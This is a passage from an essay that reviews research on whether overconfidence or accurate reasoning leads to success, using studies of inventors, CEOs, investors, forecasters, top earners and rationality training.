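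The most direct evidence on ignoring bad odds comes from the Canadian inventors Kahneman discussed in his talk. In *The Return to Independent Invention* (2003), Thomas Åstebro followed 1,091 inventions that the advisory service had assessed. Only 75 reached the market. Of those, six earned returns above 1,400% and 60% lost money.

Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that about half of the inventors who received the most discouraging grades gave up, and that the rest typically doubled their losses before quitting. Only five of 411 inventions with the lowest grade reached the market, and none succeeded. Inventors chose for themselves whether to continue, so this was not an experiment, and some may have continued because they enjoyed the work or had already spent so much. Kahneman remarks that extreme success requires optimism, and the few large winners had accepted poor odds. But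 these figures suggest a limit to his remark, because continuing after the clearest warnings doesn't seem to have produced any winners.

### Executives

Executives' forecasts can be very overprecise. In a study by Itzhak Ben-David and colleagues (2013), summarized in *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022), finance chiefs at large American companies gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. The actual return fell within those ranges only 33% of the time. The result includes no comparison with less senior staff, so it doesn't show that executives are worse calibrated than the people who work for them.

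Most studies of chief executives infer overconfidence from what the executives do with their own money. Companies often pay executives partly in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a CEO can buy shares at $10 when the market price is $14. Exercising an option and selling the share would earn her $4 immediately. If she waits, she might gain more or lose the $4, and her job and reputation already depend on the same company. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate (2005) classified a CEO as overconfident if she still held options in the year they expired even though the market price was at least 40% above the fixed price, as it is in this example.

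Malmendier and Tate found that investment by companies with overconfident CEOs depended more on how much cash the company had. They argue that an overconfident CEO thinks investors undervalue her company, so she is reluctant to raise money by selling shares. She therefore invests too much when the company has plenty of cash and too little when it doesn't. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), they found that overconfident CEOs had 65% higher odds of buying another company. When these CEOs announced a purchase, their own company's shares fell by an average of 0.90%, compared with 0.12% for other CEOs.

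A CEO may keep her stock options for reasons other than overconfidence. Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, point out that she may enjoy risk, want to delay paying tax, be following the board's instructions, or correctly believe that the shares are cheap. She may also be bad at working out when to exercise the options. They checked this using detailed interviews that a consulting firm had conducted with candidates for management jobs, 67 of whom led public companies. The nine CEOs who counted as overconfident had scored lower on general ability, including analytical skill, creativity and openness to criticism.

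This result is fragile because one group had only nine people, but it goes against the idea that overconfidence marks the most gifted leaders. The link between holding options and investing according to available cash remained after Kaplan and colleagues accounted for ability, so holding options probably reflects more than a lack of talent.

Overconfident CEOs look better in studies of innovation. In *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (2012), David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh examined American companies between 1993 and 2003. They measured overconfidence by how CEOs held options and how the press described them. Companies with overconfident CEOs spent more on research and, for a given amount of research spending, obtained more patents and more citations to those patents. Their share prices were also more volatile. The advantage in patents appeared only in innovative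 industries. But companies that already had promising research may have chosen bold CEOs, so the research, rather than the CEOs' overconfidence, may explain the patents.

Larger reviews have not supported the belief, encouraged by early work on mergers, that overconfident CEOs are generally bad for their companies. Miao, Coombs and colleagues (2023), in *CEO overconfidence and firm performance*, combined 50 samples and found a correlation of 0.13 between a CEO's overconfidence and the company's performance, after correcting for measurement error. That accounts for less than 2% of the differences in performance between companies. They estimated that the true correlation in most settings lay between −0.07 and 0.32, so in some settings overconfidence probably goes with worse results.

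Burkhard, Sirén and colleagues (2022), in *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained*, also found a positive average relationship across 199 studies, and attributed part of it to greater risk-taking. Agarwal, Edacherian and colleagues (2025), in *Governance beyond borders*, analyzed 116 results from around the world and found that the relationship depended heavily on conditions in each country, including how well the law protected shareholders and how effective company boards were.

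Combining many correlations doesn't reveal what caused them. Success can make a CEO more confident, as Kahneman suggested. The options measure could add to this problem, because it can count a CEO as overconfident only if the share price has risen well above the price in her options. But in the samples that used Malmendier and Tate's original measure, Miao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07, compared with 0.18 for measures unrelated to it, though this difference could be due to chance. The reviews also cover CEOs who already had the job. If companies dismiss those whose overconfidence does the most damage, those who remain will look better than overconfident managers in general.

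### Why promotion contests favour the overconfident

In *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (2008), Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor offered an explanation for why overconfident people might become CEOs. In their model, a board cannot observe managers' ability directly, so it promotes the one with the best results. Managers who want the promotion have a reason to take risks, and overconfident managers take more because they underestimate how risky their projects are.

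Suppose ten equally able managers are competing for a promotion that goes to whoever earns the most. Eight choose safe projects that always earn 10. The other two choose risky projects that have a 40% chance of earning 20 and otherwise earn nothing. The risky projects earn only 8 on average, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. One of the two bold managers therefore gets the promotion 64% of the time, although they make up only a fifth of the group.

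The board can reasonably judge candidates by their results if ability affects those results and it has no other evidence, because a good result is evidence of ability as well as risk-taking. But contests like this could fill the top of a company with overconfident people whose overconfidence makes them no better at their jobs. They would be more likely to win the promotion, even though their projects would earn less for the company before then.

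Goel and Thakor also argue that some overconfidence can make a CEO more valuable to shareholders. Shareholders can spread their money across many companies, so they want the CEO to accept any project with a positive expected value. She has much more to lose from a failure, so she may turn good projects down. An overconfident CEO trusts her own information too much, which can offset her caution.

For example, suppose projects of a certain kind lose 8 on average, and the CEO receives a report on one of them. The report deserves a weight of one half, so if it predicts a gain of 10, the project's expected value is 1. Because she dislikes risk, she accepts only projects that she expects to gain at least 3. The table shows what happens when she gives the report more weight than it deserves.

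| Weight she gives the report | Report predicts +10 (true expected value +1) | Report predicts +4 (true expected value −2) | Total expected value for shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (accurate) | Expects +1, rejects | Expects −2, rejects | 0 |
| 0.67 (somewhat overconfident) | Expects +4, accepts | Expects 0, rejects | +1 |
| 0.95 (very overconfident) | Expects +9.1, accepts | Expects +3.4, accepts | −1 |

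The company does best with a moderately overconfident CEO, so Goel and Thakor expect boards to fire CEOs who are much too timid or much too overconfident. The company's value rises with the CEO's overconfidence and then falls, which resembles a bell curve but not the one in the bell-curve claim. Shareholders would do just as well with an accurate CEO whom the board persuaded to take a little more risk, and companies pay executives in options partly to encourage this.

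### Investors

Unlike a founder, a small investor has nobody to impress, and her confidence doesn't affect share prices or how companies perform. False beliefs should therefore rarely help her invest.

*Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), by Brad Barber and Terrance Odean, studied 66,465 American households with accounts at a discount broker. Between 1991 and 1996, the households that traded most earned 11.4% a year after costs, while the market returned 17.9%. At those rates, $10,000 would grow over six years to about $19,100 for the frequent traders and $26,900 in the market. Before costs, the households that traded most did about as well as those that traded least, but they paid much more in commissions and other trading costs.

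Barber and Odean blamed overconfidence, because people who overrate their own information will see opportunities where there aren't any. But they did not measure the investors' beliefs, and people may trade for fun. In *Boys Will Be Boys* (2001), they used sex as a rough proxy for overconfidence, since psychologists had found men to be more overconfident than women about subjects like finance. Men traded 45% more than women, and trading reduced their returns by 2.65 percentage points a year, compared with 1.72 for women. Men and women differ in other ways that could affect trading, so this is at most weak evidence that overconfidence was the cause.

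Markus Glaser and Martin Weber (2007) measured overconfidence more directly by giving a questionnaire to 215 customers of an online broker. Investors who thought they were more skilled than others (overplacement) traded more. Those who gave overly narrow ranges for numerical answers (overprecision) did not, even though many economic theories attribute excessive trading to overprecision. But overprecise participants earned less in an experimental market run by Bruno Biais and colleagues (2005). Overplacement may therefore matter more for how often people trade, and overprecision for how much they earn from trading.

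Of the three groups, investors show most clearly that overconfidence goes with more trading and lower average returns. A few heavy traders get rich and may credit their boldness. But frequent trading is a much worse bet than founding a company, because its costs are certain and the typical trader has no advantage over the person on the other side.

### Who gains from the mistakes?

A person's loss from overconfidence may be someone else's gain, as in trading, where much of the money lost goes to others. Barber, Odean and two colleagues (2009) used records of all trading on the Taiwan stock exchange and found that individual investors lost the equivalent of 2.2% of the country's annual output. Some of this went to brokers and taxes, and some to banks and other institutions that traded against them.

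An overconfident founder may instead create something new. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers. But De Meza and colleagues cite work by Erik Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley showing that most new businesses start small, stay small and don't innovate, and they advise caution about policies that encourage people to start businesses. An optimist who opens a fifth café on a street that can support four may lose money without doing anyone else much good.

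An overconfident person's decision can give others information even when it fails. *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2001) considers people who make the same kind of decision one after another and can see what others chose, but not why. Sensible people may start copying each other too early, and then their choices reveal nothing new. An overconfident person relies too heavily on his own information, so his choice shows others what he knows.

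Suppose farmers in a valley choose in turn between maize and wheat, and only one of them will grow well there. Each farmer has a private tip that is right 70% of the time. If the first two plant maize, a sensible third farmer will plant maize even if her tip favours wheat, because the evidence is two to one for maize. Everyone after her will reason the same way. When the first two farmers agree, there is about a 16% chance that the whole valley plants the wrong crop.

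Suppose the third and fourth farmers are overconfident and follow their own tips, and the others know this. Each lowers his own chance of being right from 84% to 70%. But if both plant wheat, the evidence is balanced again and later farmers use their own tips again. This eventually raises later farmers' average chance of being right to about 90%. If a hundred farmers come after them, the group gains several good harvests, while the two overconfident farmers each take a small expected loss. The benefit depends on there being only a few overconfident people, because if everyone in the valley ignored everyone else, each farmer's chance of being right would stay at 70%.

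The argument also depends on others learning from what overconfident people do. If a founder keeps her failures secret, later founders may repeat them. The argument also gives an individual no reason to become overconfident, unless he cares enough about the group to accept the loss.

The physicist Joseph Weber built detectors for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts, and announced in 1969 that he had found some. Other physicists could not reproduce his results, but Weber defended them until he died in 2000. In 2015, LIGO, a much larger project that used a different method, made the first confirmed detection. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen notes in *Is there a tension between creativity and accuracy?* that LIGO's leaders repeatedly credited Weber's work as a major stimulus for their own. He concludes that Weber's unreasonable belief sped up important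 discoveries.

Nielsen wrote this in a debate with Julia Galef, a writer on rationality. Galef thought overconfidence stifles experimentation, because most people trust conventional wisdom too much and so reject strange ideas. Nielsen replied that overconfidence in a popular belief is different from overconfidence in an idea that hardly anyone shares. In his experience, people who pursue their own unusual ideas are often sympathetic to other people's unusual ideas. This fits the evidence that people who overestimate themselves on one task don't necessarily do so on another.

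Galef also suggested getting the benefits without the error by throwing oneself into an idea for a while as if certain of it. Nielsen thinks many creative people need something stronger. He describes a "creative cocoon" of stories they tell themselves to protect a new idea from their own doubts, possibly for years. His example is the physicist Richard Feynman, who told himself that his competitors were on the wrong track and he was on the right one. "Even if it's an illusion, it still makes me go," Feynman said. He later gave up the idea, but the work he had put into it led him to something else.

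Feynman's case is weaker evidence that false beliefs help than it looks. He apparently knew that what he was telling himself might be an illusion, and Nielsen says he was good at finding errors in the details of his work. This is close to what Galef recommended. Weber fits the argument better, because he was mistaken and remained so. But his claims were useful partly because other physicists tested them carefully and rejected them. It is also unclear how much of his influence came from the mistake. He built working equipment and convinced people that the search was worth attempting. He could have done both while admitting that he hadn't found anything yet, although fewer people might have paid attention.

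Galef pointed out that innovation is only one area of life, and that allocating charitable funds or planning a military campaign might reward accuracy more. Nielsen answered that he had never meant his claim to be general. But he added that people deciding which research to fund have to ask experts, and many experts will be speaking from inside their own cocoons, so a belief that keeps a scientist going can mislead the people who rely on her judgment.

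## Are more accurate thinkers more successful?

Studies of founders and executives look for signs of bias. Other studies give ordinary adults a reasoning test and check whether those who score well have better lives. In most of these studies they do, though the difference is often small. The bell-curve claim is about accurate beliefs, but many of the tests also measure consistency and intelligence, so how relevant a result is to the claim depends on the questions in the test.

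### Avoiding bad outcomes

In 2007 the decision researchers Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published a six-part test of "decision-making competence" for adults. The questions below are based on examples in *Adult – Decision Making Competence*, a guide to the test from the UBC Sauder business school, and in the three researchers' 2020 review, *Decision-Making Competence*.

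| Part | Sample question | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Is it true that alcohol causes dehydration, and how sure are you? | Accurate belief |
| Social norms | How many people your age, out of 100, think stealing is sometimes OK? | Accurate belief |
| Risk perception | How likely are you to have a car accident next year? How likely are you not to? | Consistent belief |
| Framing | Would you save 600 of 1,200 animals for certain, or take a 75% chance of saving 800? (Another question describes such options by how many die.) | Consistent choice |
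| Sunk costs | You have paid $100 towards a $200 ring and can't get it back. Another shop sells the ring for $90. Do you switch? | Sensible choice |
| Decision rules | Which of these five DVD players has the highest average rating? | Intelligence and care |

Only the parts on confidence and social norms compare people's beliefs with the facts. The part on risk perception checks whether people's answers are consistent with each other. A careful driver who put her chance of an accident at 90% and her chance of avoiding one at 10% would get full marks, even if her real risk was much lower.

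To see whether the scores mattered outside the laboratory, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked 360 people in Pittsburgh which of 41 bad things had happened to them in the past ten years, from bankruptcy to blisters from the sun. They counted only things that could have happened to each person, so they left out missed flights for anyone who had never flown. People who did better on the test reported fewer bad outcomes. UBC Sauder gives the correlation as 0.29, which means test scores account for about 8% of the differences between people in these outcomes.

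Intelligence could explain some of this. Test scores correlated at 0.61 with scores on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete visual patterns. However, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues report that the link with bad outcomes remained after they controlled for Raven's scores, reading comprehension and socio-economic status, though they don't say how strong it still was. They also found that intelligence matters more for some parts of the test than others. Older adults tended to do worse than younger ones at applying decision rules, which depends heavily on intelligence, but better at ignoring sunk costs.

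The same researchers looked at each bad outcome separately in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015). People in the top half of the test scores were less likely to report 33 of the 41 outcomes, including eviction and losing a home to the bank. Most of these differences shrank when the researchers controlled for age and socio-economic status. Poorer people tended to score much lower on the test and have less to fall back on when something goes wrong, so having money probably explains part of the apparent benefit of good decisions.

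However, high scorers were more likely to have owed over $5,000 on a credit card, perhaps because banks lend them more, and to have got lost while driving.

A list of misfortunes is also an odd measure of success. A founder who went bankrupt twice before making a fortune would score badly, while a clerk who never took a risk might score very well. The results therefore concern the rising part of the bell curve, where even people who believe the claim would expect better reasoning to help.

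### Puzzles with tempting answers

The Cognitive Reflection Test measures whether people stop to check an answer that feels right. In one of its three puzzles, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Ten cents comes to mind first, but the answer is five cents. The test also measures how good people are with numbers.

In *Cognitive reflection predicts real-life decision outcomes* (2015), Juanchich, Dewberry and colleagues gave 384 British adults the puzzles and a British version of the list of misfortunes. The correlation between the two was 0.14, so the puzzles accounted for only 2% of the differences in outcomes. The link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for personality and decision-making styles, such as a habit of deciding on impulse. That test may be too strict, because if reflective people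 avoid trouble partly by acting less on impulse, controlling for impulsiveness removes some of the benefit of being reflective.

Maggie Toplak, Richard West and Keith Stanovich used a wider set of tasks in *Real‐World Correlates of Performance on Heuristics and Biases Tasks* (2016). In one kind of task, people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For example, if all living things need water and roses need water, it doesn't follow that roses are living things, even though they are. People who already believe a conclusion often miss a gap in the argument. Toplak and her co-authors also measured habits of thought, such as avoiding superstition, and asked people about their finances, driving, gambling, drug use and computer security.

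People who reasoned better reported fewer problems. Toplak and her co-authors call the link modest, and it remained after they controlled for education and sex. But education only partly reflects intelligence, so intelligence could still explain some of the remaining link.

It isn't clear that such tasks measure a single trait called rationality. In *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, Erceg, Galić and Bubić found in two studies that the tasks had very little in common. Most of what they shared came from skill with numbers and from actively open-minded thinking, which roughly means being willing to look for evidence against one's own views. That willingness is close to accuracy-seeking, so it may be more relevant to the bell-curve claim than the tasks are.

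There is some evidence that it helps at work. In Erceg, Galić and Buljan Šiber's *Testing the Theory of Good Thinking and Deciding in Organizational Setting*, subordinates gave better ratings for decision quality to managers who were more open-minded in this sense. But these managers also tended to have more satisfied staff, and people who like their boss may rate everything about her highly.

### Consistent choices and wealth

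Wealth is closer to what most people mean by success than a list of misfortunes is. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) compared people's wealth with the consistency of their choices. In each of 25 rounds, 1,182 Dutch adults divided points between a blue and a red account, and the exchange rate between blue and red points changed from round to round. At the end, a computer randomly picked one round and one of its two accounts for each person, who received €0.25 for each point in that account.

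Suppose that in one round a red point costs as much as two blue points, and a woman takes 20 blue and 40 red. She could have had 40 blue and 30 red, so she seems to prefer her choice to that, and therefore also to 40 blue and 20 red. In another round a blue point costs as much as two red points, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red. This time she could have had 30 blue and 40 red, which is better than 20 blue and 40 red, so she seems to have the opposite preference. No set of preferences could explain both choices.

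The researchers scored people by how much their budgets would have to shrink before all such contradictions disappeared. In this example, the budgets would have to shrink by 20%, which gives a score of 0.80. The average score was 0.88.

Everyone knew the odds, so the test doesn't measure whether people have accurate beliefs about the world. It also doesn't measure whether their preferences make sense. Someone who always put everything in the blue account, even when red points were cheaper, would get a perfect score.

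Even so, more consistent people were richer. Choi and colleagues studied the person who handled each household's finances. In their main sample of 517 households, a consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more household wealth, after they controlled for income, education, occupation and other characteristics. Without the control for education, the figure would have risen only to about 19%.

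Intelligence seemed to matter somewhat more than consistency. When the researchers added scores on the bat-and-ball test, the effect of consistency fell somewhat, and each extra right answer on that test was associated with about 12% more wealth. But the two scores had a correlation of only 0.19, so the consistency score was not just another measure of intelligence.

Households with more consistent managers kept less of their wealth in bank accounts and were more likely to own a home. Dutch tax law strongly favoured home owners, so buying was often a good financial decision. This makes it more plausible that good decisions caused some of the extra wealth. But the study can't rule out that something else, such as growing up in a family that talked about money, made people both consistent and rich.

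The richest household in the data had about €4 million, and the main analysis left out the very richest. The study therefore can't show what happens among people with hundreds of times as much.

### Does ability level off at the top?

A study of ordinary adults could easily miss a drop at the top, because a random sample of 1,000 people has only about ten from the top 1%. Military records cover enough people to solve this problem. Sweden, Finland and Norway tested the cognitive ability of most young men when they were liable for military service, and researchers can link the results to the men's later earnings.

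Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared cognitive ability with wages and job prestige for 59,000 Swedish men. Ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, it levelled off at about one standard deviation above the average, which is higher than roughly 84% of people. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Ability also levelled off, though less sharply, in the most prestigious jobs. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to differences in ability.

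This looks a bit like the top of a bell curve, but Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found that in Finland the curve got steeper towards the top instead of levelling off. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings had an average ability around the 60th percentile. Average ability was around the 68th percentile for those at the 90th percentile of earnings, and around the 80th for the top 1% of earners.

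Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg then studied records of over 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. Their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports a very similar pattern in the two countries. Hardly any top earners had the lowest test scores.

Nobody seems to know why Sweden is different. Terviö suggests that the countries' records may separate earnings from investment income differently, which would matter most for high earners. Some future top earners in Sweden may also not have tried very hard on the test, which Swedish men took before their service began and Finnish men took in their first weeks as conscripts. Terviö found neither explanation fully convincing, because each would have to affect the top tenth of earners while leaving everyone else's results almost the same.

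Even the top 1% is a broad group for testing the bell-curve claim, since it would include many senior doctors and managers as well as any founders of giant companies. The Finnish records that Terviö used replaced the highest wages with a single typical figure, which hides the difference between high and extraordinary pay. Earnings also leave out growth in the value of shares, the source of most founders' fortunes.

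More importantly, cognitive ability is different from rationality. The Finnish test asked men to complete patterns, do arithmetic and answer questions about words. Someone could be excellent at all of these and still be certain that his failing company will recover. Intelligent people may find it easier to work out what the evidence shows, but they can also choose not to look at it. Decision-making competence has a correlation of 0.61 with scores on Raven's matrices, so intelligence accounts for about 37% of the variance in competence, which leaves room for many clever people to make bad decisions. We therefore can't infer from the Swedish result that top earners have less accurate beliefs, or from the Finnish result that they have more accurate ones.

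A direct test would give the same calibration questions to people at every level of success, with enough of them at the very top to detect a drop. None of these studies did that, so they don't test the hump in the bell-curve claim. The survey of stock market forecasts used the right kind of question, but only finance chiefs answered it.

### Famous experts and accurate forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock came closer to a direct test within one profession. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They estimated the chances of events such as a change of government, and Tetlock later compared their estimates with what happened. The better-known experts tended to be more overconfident and less accurate than the lesser-known ones.

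Tetlock also tested undergraduates who had read only short briefings, and they did worse than the experts. If fame counts as success, accuracy rises with success and then falls, much as the bell-curve claim predicts. The comparison is rough, though, because the students were beginners, not experts whose careers had failed.

Fame also depends less on being right than most kinds of success do. Few television viewers check old forecasts, so a pundit may lose nothing by making forecasts that would lose a trader money. Tetlock found that experts who explained most events with one big idea made worse forecasts than those who drew on many smaller ones. But a single big idea makes a clear, confident story that suits television. Producers who choose guests for their confidence will therefore tend to pick the less accurate experts, even if fame had no influence on what those experts believe.

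Tetlock's later work looked at accurate people instead. Between 2011 and 2015 he helped run the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency. Each year the project called the most accurate 2% or so "superforecasters". They were much more accurate than the other volunteers, but the difference in intelligence was fairly small. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that superforecasters scored higher on intelligence tests than about 80% of the public, while the other volunteers scored higher than about 70%.

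Most of what Tetlock and Gardner say about superforecasters' careers is anecdotal. One was a retired employee of the US Department of Agriculture, and another had been a computer programmer. Some later worked for a company that sells forecasts. They sound like comfortable professionals, as the bell-curve claim would predict for the most rational people, but a simpler explanation is that answering hundreds of questions about foreign elections takes a lot of spare time. Retired people have more of it than chief executives, so the tournament would have attracted few extremely successful people even if they were excellent forecasters. Skill at forecasting world events is also hard to sell, and good forecasters may have little interest in getting rich.

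### Reasoning well in one's own trade

A person may reason well at work and badly elsewhere. The LessWrong essay *Explicit and tacit rationality* gives the example of Oprah Winfrey, who grew up poor and became a billionaire. Winfrey has attributed her success partly to letting "the energy of the universe" lead her. The essay argues that she must still have made thousands of fairly good decisions, which required judging their likely consequences well. It calls this tacit rationality, meaning good judgment that a person can use but can't necessarily explain. Explicit rationality shows up when people discuss logic and probability.

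According to the essay, people develop tacit rationality when they get quick feedback. A talk-show host soon finds out whether viewers liked an episode. She gets no such feedback about how the universe works, or about why she became successful, since she has only one career to judge from. Interviewers tend to ask famous people about these subjects, which could make them look less rational than they are in their work.

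Research on particular skills supports part of this. Weather forecasters get feedback every day, and Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that American forecasters were very well calibrated about rain. In a 1985 study by Terezinha Carraher and colleagues, five Brazilian children who worked in street markets got 98% of their sums right when selling to customers, but only 37% right on similar sums presented as written arithmetic. The sample was very small, but the gap is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation.

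Feedback has to be clear as well as quick. The most active investors saw the results of their trades within days or weeks, but luck affects any one trade so much that they could easily learn the wrong lesson. A commenter on the essay who had spent several years on start-ups doubted that founders get quick feedback at all, because it can take a lot of work to find out whether an idea is viable. If so, founders may learn to judge job candidates or sales pitches well, because they see many of them, but learn much less about their chances of building a giant company.

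Another commenter objected that the essay's argument is circular. If winning proves that someone is rational, no winner could be irrational, and it would be meaningless to ask whether rationality leads to success. The essay does need evidence of Winfrey's judgment apart from her wealth, especially since great success is partly luck.

A third commenter pointed out that even if most successful people are irrational, that doesn't show that irrationality helps. Suppose that 99% of people are irrational but only 90% of millionaires are. A rational person would then be 11 times as likely as an irrational one to be a millionaire.

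If people's judgment varies a lot from one subject to another, general tests will understate how much it contributes to success. Suppose restaurant owners' success correlates at 0.6 with their judgment about restaurants, and this judgment correlates at 0.3 with their scores on a general reasoning test. If the scores are related to success only through this judgment, their correlation with success will be 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. That is about as weak as the links in the studies of misfortunes, even though good judgment matters a great deal in this example.

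General tests still have some value. People who do well on one part of the decision-making competence test tend to do well on the others, and overprecision was fairly consistent across the tasks that baseball fans attempted. People therefore seem to carry some habits of thought from one subject to another. This could be a problem for someone who succeeds in one field and then moves to another, because she may remain confident without the feedback that made her confidence reasonable.

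Researchers could test for tacit rationality without assuming it. They might ask talk-show hosts to predict the size of each episode's audience before the episode airs, then compare the forecasts of the most successful hosts with those of moderately successful hosts. If the most successful hosts forecast their audiences better but did worse on general questions, they would be reasoning well about what matters to their careers. If they did worse on both, the bell-curve claim would have much stronger support.

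## Has training in rationality made people more successful?

People who reason well tend to have slightly better lives, but that doesn't show that learning to reason better improves someone's life. Members of the online rationalist community have been trying to find out whether it does since 2009, when Yudkowsky started LessWrong. They study probability and common errors of judgment to make their beliefs more accurate. Many expected this to make them more successful, and one of their slogans was "rationalists should win".

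According to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the community's best-known writers, the slogan began as a point about decision theory. One way of choosing is more rational than another if it predictably leaves people better off. Readers then took the slogan as a promise that rationality would improve their own lives.

### Do rationalists win?

Alexander doubted the promise early on. In *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great* (2009), he accepted that ordinary good sense has large benefits, but asked what people gain by going beyond the level of an intelligent person who understands science. Another member had asked readers how such study had helped them. Only a handful replied, and most of the benefits they listed weren't very practical. Alexander guessed that the correlation between this extra rationality and success was about 0.1. If so, someone more rational than 84% of people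 would on average be more successful than only about 54%.

In a 2018 comment, he proposed dropping the slogan. He could see why knowing the truth ought to help people choose well, but thought this "doesn't resemble reality". He also worried that promising success had attracted people who wanted self-help, and that the community might start to tolerate techniques with little evidence behind them, which would make it worse at judging what is true.

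*Where are all the successful rationalists?* (2020), an essay on the blog Applied Divinity Studies, named a few candidates, including the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Will MacAskill. But its author felt counting them was cheating, because they had succeeded largely by convincing others that rationalism was important. The author thought someone starting a company would learn more from books about business strategy than from abstract reasoning about markets, and admitted to reading rationalist blogs mainly to feel less alone.

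Some readers replied that most rationalists want to be thinkers and writers, so it is unsurprising that few are rich. Others thought that persuading people should count as success if the ideas are true and important. One reader predicted that a poll would show that over a quarter of superforecasters had some contact with the rationalist community, but later said this was probably wrong. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, someone asked how much success people should have expected.

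When the argument resumed in 2025, one commenter estimated that long-term rationalists earn 5 to 10 times as much as comparable people, largely because a few made fortunes as entrepreneurs or early cryptocurrency investors. The commenter's main example was about $100 billion of shares in the AI company Anthropic, which they said were heavily concentrated among rationalists.

Another member questioned the comparison group. Many rationalists are software engineers, and the ones this member knew were not noticeably more successful than other software engineers. Surveys of people who read Alexander's blog showed incomes typical of American technology workers, with no sign of a five- or tenfold advantage. The member also objected to using an average. If one person in a group of 9.6 million has $423 billion and everyone else has nothing, the group's average wealth is still about $44,000.

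### Why the mean and the median disagree

Suppose 1,000 people who aren't rationalists each earn $160,000 a year. Of 1,000 rationalists, 999 earn $150,000 and one makes $1 billion by selling a company. The rationalists' mean income is then $1.15 million, about seven times the other group's. But their median income, which is what the person in the middle earns, is $150,000, 6% less than the other group's.

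The commenter who gave the high estimate preferred mean income to median income because many rationalists had deliberately taken long shots. Someone who plans to give money away may value the tenth million almost as much as the first, so they can reasonably accept a small chance of a fortune. On this view, judging rationalists by their median income is like judging a start-up investor by the median company in their portfolio. A critic replied that the investor owns shares in hundreds of companies, while each founder has only one. Someone deciding whether to study rationality for her own benefit is more like the founder, so she should care a lot about the typical outcome.

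The mean is also an unreliable predictor of what the next thousand rationalists will earn. If many of the fortunes come from shares in one company, they rise and fall together, so a hundred rich employees are closer to one lucky outcome than to a hundred independent ones. The people who joined that company may also have had skills and interests that would have made them rich without LessWrong.

Still, if the fortunes are as concentrated among rationalists as the commenter thinks, they are some evidence against the bell-curve claim, because they suggest that people who at least try to hold accurate beliefs can reach the very top. But nobody in the exchange had measured how accurate those people's beliefs are.

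### What happened in the training studies?

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that grew out of the community, runs workshops on thinking and getting things done. In 2012 it randomly admitted 15 applicants to an early programme and used 17 others as a comparison group. A year later, the participants' income, happiness and exercise had not visibly improved. But the study had so few people that it could have detected only a very large effect on income.

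A larger study, Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study*, had no comparison group. It compared people's answers just before a four-day CFAR workshop with their answers about a year later. Of 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. Participants had become a little happier and more satisfied with life, and clearly more satisfied with their work. The gain in work satisfaction would move the average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. Participants also said they planned their projects better and felt less stuck. Their income and working hours did not change significantly.

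Keys gives several reasons for caution. People who have attended a workshop that recommends planning for obstacles know they are supposed to say they do it. People who gained nothing may have ignored the second survey, and if nobody who skipped it changed at all, the real improvements would be only 69% as large as the measured ones. Some participants may also have signed up at a bad time in their lives and would have recovered anyway. Keys asked five CFAR staff members, who guessed on average that people arrive at a slightly better time than usual, but these were guesses by people who ran the workshops.

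The study also didn't find that participants became more accurate, so it can't show that greater accuracy made anyone happier. One logic puzzle was solved by 34% of those who saw it before the workshop and 43% of those who saw it afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the tests of calibration and two other biases, participants showed no significant bias even before the workshop, which left little room to detect an improvement.

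There is better evidence that training can make forecasts more accurate. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some of its volunteers to up to an hour of training a year, which taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened in the past. In each of the four years, trained forecasters scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones on a measure based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome. A 10% improvement is like being 28.5 percentage points off instead of 30. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that the training also improved calibration. Collins's *Better forecasting* calls this a rare exception, because there is otherwise limited evidence that teaching people to overcome their biases improves their decisions. The project didn't follow its volunteers' careers, so it's unknown whether better forecasting helped their careers.

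Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether people use debiasing training when nobody reminds them of it. Business students in Paris played a detective game that taught them to look for evidence against their own hunches. In a separate class, students had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. Two graphs together showed that the engine would almost certainly fail, but this was easy to miss from either graph alone. The analysis covered 290 students. Among those who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had.

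The students did not know that the game and the class were connected, which is a strength of the study. But they had picked their own dates for the game, and those who played it before the class scored somewhat higher on a test of reflective thinking. The difference in decisions between the two groups remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this. Even so, most of the trained students made the wrong choice, and no real money was at stake.

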